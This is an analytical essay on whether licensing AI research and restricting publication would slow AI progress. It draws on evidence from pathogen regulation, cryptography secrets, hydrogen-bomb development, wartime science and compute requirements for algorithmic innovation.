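After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the rules for laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs and toxins. Scientists now need government approval, including a security check, and their laboratories must register. The law excludes fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes, among others. Anyone who keeps these materials without a peaceful purpose can go to prison for up to ten years. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported that prominent biologists were afraid after the first prosecutions.

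The system is close to a research licence, but the government usually approves applicants. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) reports that by the end of 2012 it had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities. Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the system, and had co-chaired the committee that designed an earlier version, but he still describes ways the rules hindered research. More than one well-known scientist publicly gave up this research to avoid them. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security improvements, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate.

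The field still grew. In a 2010 study that Morse summarises, Dias and colleagues counted papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus before and after the rules changed. The yearly number rose markedly, and more institutions took part. New scientists also joined, although many did not stay. Some of those who left may have been students who changed subject after their degrees. The growth was probably due mainly to research funding, which rose sharply after the attacks. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* also records an increase in the number of facilities able to do such work.

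Dias and colleagues found a clearer effect on cost. The table shows research papers per million dollars of funding, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover, as the comparison.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 |

The cost per paper rose 5.7-fold for anthrax and 2.3-fold for Ebola, but it also rose 1.5-fold for *Klebsiella*. Dividing by that general increase leaves about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the burden of the rules. Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research or for the price of animal experiments in secure laboratories. A sudden increase in funding may also have paid for less productive projects.

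If the rules caused all of the extra cost, and budgets had stayed fixed, scientists could have done only 27% as much anthrax research and 66% as much Ebola research. With no duplicated effort, an idea that would otherwise take six months to find would take 22 months after a reduction as large as anthrax's and 9 months after one as large as Ebola's. In practice, the government spent more and got more research. AI companies could also spend more if a licence only made their work more expensive, so paperwork alone would probably remove few of the searchers who matter.

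How much a licence delays discovery depends heavily on the share of applications the government refuses. Suppose a licence covers 60% of the world's research effort, and 10% of the researchers it covers stop work rather than apply. If the government refuses 5% of applications and everyone obeys, a six-month wait grows by about 17 days. If it refuses 90%, the wait grows by about seven months, or by about five years if the licence also covers the whole world. The evidence from pathogens therefore gives reason to doubt that a permissive licence would cause much delay, but it is little help in predicting the effect of a strict one.

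Permissive licensing can still give a government a record of who is doing the research. When the FBI investigated the anthrax letters, it asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium. The list was probably incomplete, because the rules at the time required laboratories to register only if they sent or received samples. A government that had already licensed AI researchers would know whom to contact if it later decided to refuse licences for some kinds of work.

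### When scientists die or lose their posts

The deaths of leading scientists show what happens when a field loses one important person but stays open to everyone else. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields of eminent life scientists who died early. Their earlier working paper covered 452 such scientists. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, but non-collaborators published 8.6% more on average. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

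This supports the futility argument against a licence that stops only a few prominent people, because others may take their place and may even do better work. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leaders of a field, and that they also faced barriers to getting resources and having their ideas accepted. But a strict licence, such as one granted only to the largest AI laboratories, would exclude these outsiders, whereas a leader's death leaves the field open to them.

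From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars and political opponents from German universities, including some of the best physicists, chemists and mathematicians in the world. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost many people with departments that lost few. In a study published in 2012, he found no evidence that scientists who kept their posts became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very eminent ones. But he had found in an earlier study that doctoral students in mathematics did considerably worse where the best professors had gone, and he later found that departments that had lost scientists were still less productive decades afterwards.

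Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad, so Germany lost more than the world did. When researchers move out of a regulator's reach, c, the share of the world's effort that the licence covers, falls. Waldinger's results also suggest that losing people can do more damage in the long run than in the first few years, because experienced scientists can work without nearby colleagues but students need good teachers. AI research relies more on large teams than physics or mathematics did in the 1930s, so losing colleagues might matter more now.

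### Would the most dangerous researchers carry on?

Critics of licensing can accept that most researchers would stop and still expect progress to continue. The researchers who carried on would differ from those who stopped. They might be more determined, less scrupulous or backed by a government, and they could account for a much larger share of discoveries than of researchers.

The delay a licence causes could depend heavily on which researchers it stops. Suppose the most able tenth of researchers account for half the chance of finding an idea, nobody duplicates work, and a licence stops nine researchers out of every ten. If those who remain are typical, a six-month wait for the idea becomes five years. If they are the most able tenth, it becomes one year, and if none of the most able remain, it becomes nine years.

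The stem-cell figures partly support the critics, because the leading universities recovered best. But those universities had donors and lawyers to help them continue legally. Under a criminal ban, researchers at such prominent universities would be easier to watch. Able researchers also have good alternatives, so they may be among the first to leave, as some well-known pathogen researchers were. None of these studies shows that the more determined researchers tend to be the more able ones.

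People who favour licensing reply that even able and determined researchers do less when they lose colleagues, money and recruits. Waldinger's work gives little evidence that losing colleagues has this effect, at least in the short run. The evidence on money is better. American institutions outside the top 25 suffered a larger and more lasting fall in stem-cell research, and Furman and colleagues' interviews suggest that places more dependent on federal funds were hit harder. The loss of recruits matters more over time. An underground group of 30 that lost 10% of its members each year and could not safely recruit would have about ten left after a decade.

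How well this reply works depends on who breaks the rules. Scher considers three main kinds of violator. Established AI companies have the most skill, but they generally obey the law and the authorities know where they are. Rogue academics may have strong beliefs and little money, and Scher expects them to make progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all. A secret state project is much harder to deal with, because a government can supply salaries, computers and recruits, and can protect its researchers from prosecution.

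Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might work on a different kind of AI without attracting attention. A project with 200 researchers would have 4% as many people as the 5,000 at today's leading companies, which is within Scher's range for the effort that would remain. Its chance of success could be well above 4% if it hired from the few hundred people who may be critical. Strict licensing elsewhere might make them easier to hire by putting some of them out of work, which is a practical reason for governments to pay displaced researchers well.

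## What happens when ideas are not published

A secret AI project could avoid a lot of work by reading published research. A licence that restricts publication as well as research would remove some of that help, which could delay progress in two ways. Outsiders would take longer to get an unpublished idea, because they would have to discover it themselves. Later ideas that build on it would also be delayed, because fewer people would know about it. The futility argument covers only the first delay, but the second may be longer.

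### Why multiples need a shared literature

People who make the same discovery at about the same time have usually read the same things. The four image-captioning groups of 2014 would probably not have finished so close together if each had needed to work out on its own what it learned from other people's papers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, sketches a model of this, which he describes as too simple to be realistic. Building an AI system takes k key ideas, and each researcher has the same discovery rate r for every one of them. The chance that a researcher working alone for y years finds all the ideas is

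(1 − e^(−ry))^k

If n researchers share what they find, the chance is

(1 − e^(−rny))^k

Suppose there are ten research groups, each with a 20% chance of finding any given idea within five years. The table shows the chance that at least one group has all the necessary ideas by then.

| Ideas needed | Ten groups that publish | Two secretive companies with five groups each | Ten secretive groups |
|---|---|---|---|
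| 1 | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 34% |
| 5 | 57% | 26% | 0.3% |

If a system needs only one idea, secrecy affects who can use the idea but not the chance that somebody finds it. If it needs five, ten groups have a better than even chance of success when they publish and almost none when they keep their ideas secret. Secrecy lowers the chance less if the groups belong to two large companies, which is closer to how AI research works now. The model probably exaggerates the effect because it leaves out leaks, substitute ideas and clues from rivals' products.

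### Public-key cryptography

The clearest evidence on how long secrecy can delay an idea comes from cases where one group kept an idea secret and outsiders later found it independently. Until the 1970s, almost everyone assumed that two people could not exchange secret messages unless they already shared a secret key, so armed forces had to produce and deliver enormous numbers of keys. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that there was no incentive to look for something "so clearly impossible".

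Ellis changed his mind after coming across a Bell Telephone report from 1944. It described a telephone system in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line to hide the caller's voice, then subtracts the same noise. The two people share no secret, but only the receiver knows what to subtract. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a proof that something similar was possible for ordinary encrypted messages.

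His proof used impossibly large tables, and he left it to better mathematicians to find a practical method. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) described one in November 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product openly. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from the product.

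Two months later, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described another method, and Williamson then thought of a simpler one for agreeing on a key. Two people openly choose a base, such as 5, and a modulus, such as 23. Each also picks a secret number, say 3 for the first person and 7 for the second. The first divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The second does the same with 5⁷ and sends 17. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and divides by 23 again, and both get a remainder of 14. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees everything they send can't work out the result in a reasonable time.

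Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976, and that November they published a key-agreement method almost identical to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method, in April 1977. The general idea therefore stayed secret for nearly six and a half years before outsiders found it, and Cocks's method for nearly three and a half. The interval for the key-agreement method is unclear because Williamson wrote it up only in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published theirs, but Ellis says Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

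The outsiders seem to have worked independently. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997. The journalist Duncan Campbell reports in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that Diffie accepts GCHQ's claim. Judith Field, a historian of mathematics, was less satisfied with the evidence because GCHQ had released the papers only as web pages, without copies of the originals.

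GCHQ's secrecy may also have slowed its own mathematicians. Nearly four years passed before anyone at the agency turned Ellis's idea into a practical method. After Diffie and Hellman posed the same problem in public, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman solved it within ten months. This is only one comparison, but Cocks found his method in the same year that he joined the agency, which suggests that GCHQ spent most of the four years waiting for the right person to hear about the problem, a wait that publication shortens.

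Williamson had a similar difficulty. He doubted whether the whole approach was secure and wrote that he needed help from "someone who knows more number theory than myself". Campbell points out that an academic could have asked anyone in the world, which Williamson could not do. After the idea became public, an American who designed systems for verifying arms-control treaties read about it in Scientific American and immediately started working on a use for it. By 1986, American monitoring equipment at the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan was using RSA. Campbell concludes that GCHQ let its discovery stagnate, though he had only the papers that the agency had chosen to release.

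### Differential cryptanalysis

Another idea in cryptography, now called differential cryptanalysis, stayed secret for much longer. It is a powerful way to attack ciphers that scramble a message over repeated rounds, using a secret key in each. One such cipher is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM developed in the early 1970s and the US government adopted in 1977. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) reveals that he and others on the IBM team knew of the attack by 1974 and had designed DES to resist it.

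The attacker starts with two messages that differ in a known way. In each round, the cipher combines both messages with the same unknown key (k) by an operation called exclusive-or, in which anything applied twice cancels out:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key therefore doesn't affect the difference between the two messages. The cipher then puts the results through lookup tables, which turn some differences into others with unusually high probability. In one of the DES tables, one input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs, when an even spread would give two. By tracing likely differences through the rounds for an enormous number of message pairs, the attacker can eventually deduce the key.

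IBM's team published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. They had discussed this with the US National Security Agency, and the concern was that publishing the reasons would reveal an attack that worked against many ciphers, and so weaken an American advantage over other countries.

Researchers outside IBM reached the idea between 1988 and 1990. Bert den Boer used part of it in 1988 to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their work that year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a weakened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 19 July 1990) then showed that the method could break DES with up to 15 of its 16 rounds faster than trying every key. Outsiders therefore took at least 14 to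 16 years to find what IBM knew.

Outside researchers got little help from DES. Anyone could examine its tables, but few could tell what the designers had been trying to prevent, and many suspected them of hiding a weakness. FEAL's publication seems to have helped much more. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, credit FEAL with motivating the first version of their attack, and den Boer and Murphy were also trying to break it. For at least 14 years no outsider published the idea, and then three groups published some form of it within about two years, all after studying the same new cipher. If NTT had kept FEAL secret, these parallel discoveries might have come much later.

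### The hydrogen bomb

Five countries tested two-stage hydrogen bombs between 1952 and 1968, and each kept its design secret. In these weapons, a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage, which allows far larger explosions.

| Country | First atomic test | First two-stage test | Years between them | Years after the American test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
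| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 (disputed) | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2.2 | 14.2 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) dates the Soviet success to August 1953. But the bomb tested then was a "layer cake" of alternating light and heavy elements, and most of its energy came from fission, as the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* explains. The same article disputes Britain's claim to have tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1957. China's date is for the test that *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) counts as its first, and a larger one followed in June 1967.

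The last column overstates how long secrecy delayed the idea. A country needed an atomic bomb before it could build a hydrogen bomb, and China did not have an atomic bomb until twelve years after the American hydrogen bomb test. Most of China's lag therefore had little to do with the secrecy of the two-stage design.

Every country that built a hydrogen bomb after the United States knew that it was possible, but knowing this was not enough to build one. Billaud, who directed the French design centre, recalls that by 1965 his colleagues knew what fuel the bombs used and roughly how much the American weapons in Europe weighed. They also had much better computers than the Americans had in the late 1940s. Yet at first they did not think of separating the fission and fusion stages. They found the solution in 1967, and a tip from a foreign source hastened the successful test.

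Chinese scientists searched hard for clues. With special permission, they borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a library in Beijing and read them all. They found only one sentence about Edward Teller's "brilliant idea", with no description of the idea. Photographs were a little more useful. One of the scientists noticed that nuclear missiles were long cylinders, whereas a layer-cake bomb would be a large sphere. The Chinese had somehow obtained the Soviet layer-cake design, but it was a false lead. They studied it for about a year and decided that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb, but they were still trying to make it work in 1965.

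Spies seem to have given the Soviet Union less help with the two-stage hydrogen bomb than with the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs had passed on early American thinking about hydrogen bombs, but Britain arrested him in 1950, a year before Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the two-stage design. The British may have picked up clues when they took part in American tests in 1954.

China and France had much the same public clues, so the difference in how long they took to develop a hydrogen bomb probably comes mainly from effort. China set up a hydrogen bomb research group in December 1960, well before its first atomic test, and the group grew to almost 40 people. Its search therefore took about six years, rather than the two counted from that test. French scientists had been thinking about the problem since the late 1950s, but their Defence Ministry refused to fund the work and the government did not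 support it until 1966. This is some evidence that reducing effort can delay a discovery even when everyone knows it is possible.

### Secrets that nobody finds again

The intervals in these cases run from about three to sixteen years, much longer than the few weeks or months between recent discoveries in AI. But these cases are not a fair sample of secrets. Ellis writes that intelligence agencies normally reveal a secret only when "no further benefit can be obtained from continued secrecy", which usually means after outsiders have found it. Coppersmith also disclosed that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis only after Biham and Shamir had published it. When they asked him whether it was the strongest attack on DES that his team had known, he refused to say.

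Historians may never learn of an idea that outsiders never find, so the longest intervals between secret discovery and rediscovery are missing from the historical record. Suppose outsiders take 30 years on average to find a secret idea, and historians look back after 20 years and count only the ideas outsiders have already found. They would count about half of the ideas, and the average interval for those would be only nine years.

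Very short intervals may be missing too. If a company hides an idea and a rival publishes it a month later, the company has little reason to mention that it was first. The cases also come from fields where few outsiders were searching. Hardly any academics worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, while many thousands of people work on AI now, so similar secrets would probably not last as long.

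### When science splits in two

Economists have studied how secrecy affects later ideas by looking at times when war or politics cut groups of scientists off from each other. Clancy reviews two such studies. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018) examined the First World War, which separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and the other Central Powers. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and joint conferences largely stopped. The share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%.

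Iaria and his colleagues also measured whether the two sides were still working on the same subjects. They translated paper titles into English and used software to score how similar their topics were. They compared each title with the five most similar titles from its own side and the five most similar from the enemy side. Before the war, an American paper was about as close to work from the Central Powers as to other American work. Once the war began, the two sides' topics grew further apart every year. They stopped diverging when journals circulated freely again, but did not fully converge.

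This suggests that isolation makes multiples rarer, since people who work on different subjects are unlikely to make the same discovery. It does not show that science slowed down. To test that, Iaria and his colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on research from their own side. After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals than the others. Both groups lived through the same war, so lost access to ideas is a more likely explanation than shortages or conscription.

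The Cold War gives weaker support. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) studied how American mathematics changed when the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematicians could travel and publish freely. Americans began to cite Soviet papers much more often, which suggests that they found useful results there that they had neither read nor discovered themselves. But Clancy reports that the total number of papers and the number of citations they received changed little, whereas we might expect a burst of progress if isolation had been holding Americans back badly.

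This is evidence against the view that cutting off access to ideas greatly delays the work that builds on them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States and competed with Americans for jobs, which may have offset the benefit of their ideas. Paper counts are also a poor measure of whether mathematicians are solving harder problems.

### Duplicated work and wider searches

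People who don't know what others have done may do it again. The US patent office used to keep applications confidential until it granted a patent, which could take years. From 2000 it disclosed most of them 18 months after filing. Clancy describes a study by Lück and colleagues (2020), which found that this change reduced by 5–15% the number of later applications that overlapped with a pending one. Secrecy therefore caused some of the duplication, but most of it seems to have had other causes.

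This duplication slows the field as a whole, but it also makes stopping any one group less effective for a regulator. If the 5–15% figure is a good guide, neither effect is large.

Groups that cannot read each other's work may also explore more widely. Bostrom suggests that open projects may settle for the nearest improvement when a patient search would have found a better design. For example, a laboratory that had never read OpenAI's mistaken 2020 advice on model size might have found the Chinchilla rule sooner. A ban on publication could therefore produce some discoveries that an open field would miss, though each isolated group would have fewer ideas to build on.

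Bostrom thinks that openness probably speeds up AI by spreading techniques and reducing duplicated work, but he expects small increases in openness to have only a modest effect. He also thinks a rule favouring openness might slow research, because companies invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves. By the same reasoning, a rule favouring secrecy could encourage them to spend more on whatever research stayed legal. However, able young researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a ban would make the field less attractive to them. Bostrom was writing in 2017 about small changes in a field that published most of its work, so his estimate of a modest effect may not apply to a legal ban.

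He thinks openness matters more for how close competitors are to one another. If everyone has the same algorithms, a leading company that stops for six months to make its system safe may lose its lead. Secrecy would widen the gaps between competitors and make it easier for the leader to pause, even if it did not delay the first discovery. But it would also favour large organisations that can find every necessary idea themselves, and it could leave one company or government far ahead of everyone else.

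### How ideas get out

A ban on publication does not stop people from talking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the transformer's central attention mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can pass on in conversation. The researchers found no strong relationship between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. They list 44 ways to obtain a secret idea. The experts they consulted thought that careless or disloyal staff were a serious risk even if the adversary had few resources.

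The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know an idea. If each person independently has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance that it leaks within the year is 18% when ten people know it and 98% when 200 do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing up information so that few people have all of it. At the strictest levels of security, a company would also have to limit its researchers' travel and communication, which would slow their work. A company would see that as a drawback, but a regulator who wanted slower progress might not.

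A leaked or stolen training method is worth little to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to use it. But sometimes the people who hear about an idea do more with it than those who had it first. IBM conceived a simpler kind of processor, called RISC, in 1975 and set it aside because it had no business use. Researchers at Berkeley found out about it five years later and developed it with government money, and RISC processors now run in almost every smartphone (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*). If IBM's idea had not got out, the delay might have been much longer than five years.

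### How much secrecy already delays AI companies

The leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret, so their experience is a rough guide to what a ban on publication would do. They had let their researchers publish for about a decade, partly to recruit from universities, but Albergotti reports that this changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google shared little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic kept publishing safety research but withheld findings that would help competitors build more capable models.

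So far this secrecy seems to have delayed rivals by months rather than years. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the research group Redwood Research, Buck takes the small gap as a sign that closed companies have few important technical secrets.

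The gap between open-weight and closed models is an imperfect measure of the effect of secrecy. Developers of open-weight models have less computing power and worse data, so they would be behind even if they knew every secret. But they also train their models on the output of closed ones, so their algorithms may be further behind than their models' abilities suggest, as Buck notes.

Buck estimates that working inside a leading company would give him about as much useful information for making AI safer as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is not an estimate of how long an algorithm stays secret. He thinks algorithms have been the least important part of what insiders know, with a few exceptions, such as the training method behind OpenAI's reasoning models. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about that method.

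Another exception is the Chinchilla rule. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it, which would make it a multiple with at least three finders. This supports the futility argument, because stopping DeepMind would not have stopped the other two. But while those two kept the rule to themselves, other companies went on training models that were too large.

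A strict licence could make such secrets last longer. If rivals now take four months to find a secret idea through their own research, they would take about nine months with 46% of the effort left and no duplicated work. With 5% left, they would take almost seven years, or 18 months if λ is 0.5. But if rivals mostly learn secrets from products, former employees and gossip, having fewer researchers would make less difference. It would slow rivals mainly because fewer people would know the secret and could pass it on.

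A ban on publication alone would probably achieve less now than it would have in 2017, because the leading companies have already stopped publishing much of what gives them an advantage. It would mostly affect universities and the companies that still explain their methods. One of the most useful recent publications, DeepSeek's explanation of how to train a reasoning model, came from China, where an American ban would not apply. Chinese researchers would lose access to new American papers, but American researchers could still read Chinese ones, at least until China imposed its own ban.

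## Experiments, computing power and AI researchers

Researchers who think of a possible improvement to AI training still have to test it. Practitioners cited by Scher say that many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large models. A serious test therefore often needs a lot of computing power. This could limit unlicensed researchers, who might rediscover many ideas in private without learning which ones are worth using.

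Suppose that 20 ideas look good in small experiments but only one of them still helps in a large model. A hidden group has sixteen H100 chips, the most that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, and runs each at 40% of its top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. If a convincing test takes 10^22 operations, the group needs 18 days to test each idea and a year to test all 20. If it takes 10^23, each idea needs six months and all 20 need ten years. A company with several thousand chips could finish all 20 of the larger tests within weeks.

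### What past ideas cost to develop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett estimated how much computing power researchers used to develop past ideas. (He works with Scher and is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.) He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing used for all the experiments in the original paper and noted how powerful the hardware was.

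Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. About half would also have been possible under a limit on total computing equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The transformer was among the innovations that needed less computing. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight older chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could repeat all their experiments in 28 hours.

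Nine of the 36 needed almost no computing power, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Nobody has to train a whole model to check such a method, because it gives the same answers as the old one. But some of these methods need a lot of chips for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads the training of one model across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about fifty H100s.

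Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also infers that American export controls on chips will probably not slow it much in rival countries, which already have enough hardware for this kind of work. Both conclusions support the futility argument, because they suggest that researchers outside a licensing system could test many of the same ideas as those inside it.

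The catalogue probably understates how much computing power the discoveries took. Papers report the experiments that worked, and if a team tried nine other ideas first, it could have used ten times the published amount. Only some of the papers tested their idea in a large model, and others left that to later work. Barnett also left out the later stages of training and everything that companies kept secret. But most of these researchers had little reason to save computing power, and Barnett expects that if it were scarce, they would run smaller experiments and abandon failures sooner. His figures are therefore a lower bound on what researchers used, though they may have needed less.

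The total computing used for each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), leaving out the nine innovations that took almost none. The price of computing fell only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on each innovation nearly doubled annually. If the trends continue until 2028, a typical innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, some sixty times what the hidden group has. Barnett thinks limits at that level might slow progress, even though they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used to train their largest models in 2025.

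But researchers may be using bigger computers mainly because they have them. Barnett found that researchers with more powerful hardware tended to use more computing, and he thinks this explains at least part of the rise. A regulator could therefore be wrong to rely on the trend, because a group with sixteen chips might manage with much smaller experiments than a company would choose to run.

### Large gains and small tests

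Barnett counted every innovation equally, although some were far more valuable than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, estimates how much each innovation contributed at different scales. The older LSTM network needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest score, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The extrapolated gap was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's models and 352-fold at the scale of 2023's.

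The other innovation whose value grew with scale was the Chinchilla rule, which corrected OpenAI's advice on how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. The correction made almost no difference in small models, but by 2023 it was worth a factor of 3.7. Everything else that Gundlach and colleagues included added a combined factor of only 2.6. Multiplying these two factors by the transformer's 352 gives a total gain of roughly 3,400 times, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

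In small models the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was under 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes that the study did not test. That is about 1.5-fold a year, half the threefold rate that people usually quote. Small improvements also overlap. In one test, the separate gains from several changes multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the changes together gave only 7.9-fold. Keeping one small refinement out of use may therefore reduce a developer's total gain very little, because the others already provide part of the same gain.

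The Chinchilla rule is the best example of a discovery delayed by the need for large experiments. Researchers with small computers could hardly have noticed the mistake it corrected, since the mistake did little harm at their scale. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because finding the error required many very large training runs and because the error wasn't expensive until models became huge. Gundlach and colleagues conclude more generally that limits on computing could prevent people from discovering an improvement as well as from using it.

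The transformer, which was much more important, is an example of the opposite, because a shortage of computing power would have limited its use much more than its discovery. An eightfold gain is easy to see in a small experiment, so a few people with one good chip could have found it. They would have needed far more chips to get the full benefit, but somebody else could have supplied those after hearing about the idea.

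Small tests can also make a bad idea look good. Forethought cites research in which filtering out low-quality text helped models trained with little computing power but hurt those trained with more. An isolated group might spend months perfecting a filter that would be harmful at larger scale. Other ideas may not work at all on a small scale. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's successes only if the model sometimes succeeds, so a small model may learn little from problems that a larger one can occasionally solve. Forethought thinks this is probably true of the training behind reasoning models, but there is no conclusive evidence.

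The implications for licensing depend on whether the government also limits training. Capping the size of training runs would make scale-dependent ideas much less valuable and reduce the need to restrict research, but if training runs grow, good ideas become easier to spot. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by so much, perhaps a hundredfold, that the idea could not stay undiscovered for very long. This is a problem for the AI 2040 plan, which would let training runs grow from about 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. Delay could also make the eventual jump larger, since an idea that would bring a threefold gain today might bring a hundredfold gain by the time somebody finds it.

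All of this depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained to measure the effect of scale had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a large model of 2023. A small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the result considerably. Their analysis also stops at 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a reason to doubt that small developers are falling so far behind. It estimates how quickly the computing power needed to reach an existing level of ability is falling, and forecasts a 20-fold fall in the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. Some of this fall probably comes from distillation rather than new algorithms. If licensing and chip limits stopped the best models from improving, later developers would have less to copy and might catch up more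 slowly.

### Algorithms that might need very little computing

The need for large experiments would offer little protection if the next important algorithm could run on a few chips. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, expects that it could. He thinks today's language models will never become superintelligent but a different kind of learning algorithm will, probably within 5 to 25 years.

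Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It has roughly 100 million similar units, so Byrnes thinks one general learning method probably accounts for most of what it does. He argues that the method must be fairly simple, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet people with this one design have developed farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about how the cortex works, but the theories conflict and none has led to a useful AI system. Byrnes concludes that a powerful algorithm exists and that nobody has found it.

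*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what such an algorithm would need. It puts this at about 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed of an RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. It estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, which would be at most about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The hidden group with sixteen H100s could do that in five weeks.

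If Byrnes is right, the group's small experiment would be the full-sized system, so there would be no later, more visible stage of testing. He also expects "much more rapid iteration and testing" than language models allow. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than thirty person-years of research, which ten people could do in three years. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford to train such a system. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who play with toy models and post their code online that the possibility is hardly worth discussing.

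Few specialists agree with him. He himself estimates that more than 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect a fairly smooth path from language models to superintelligence. Several alternatives to the transformer now match it without clearly beating it, which some critics take as a sign that most of the gains come from scale. Others answer that those alternatives are all variations on the same basic approach, so their results are weak evidence about a very different one.

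Estimates of the computing required also vary widely. Yudkowsky has claimed that human-level AI would need even less than Byrnes thinks, while a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus was orders of magnitude higher. One critic of Byrnes's figure says that graphics chips reach their top speed only on large, regular blocks of arithmetic, whereas only a few of the brain's connections are active at any moment. Another calculates that storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take 100 terabytes, the memory of about 1,250 H100s. That many chips would be much harder to hide than sixteen. But this critic admits that treating each connection as one weight in a network is very rough, and a program that learns as well as the brain might not need to store all of them.

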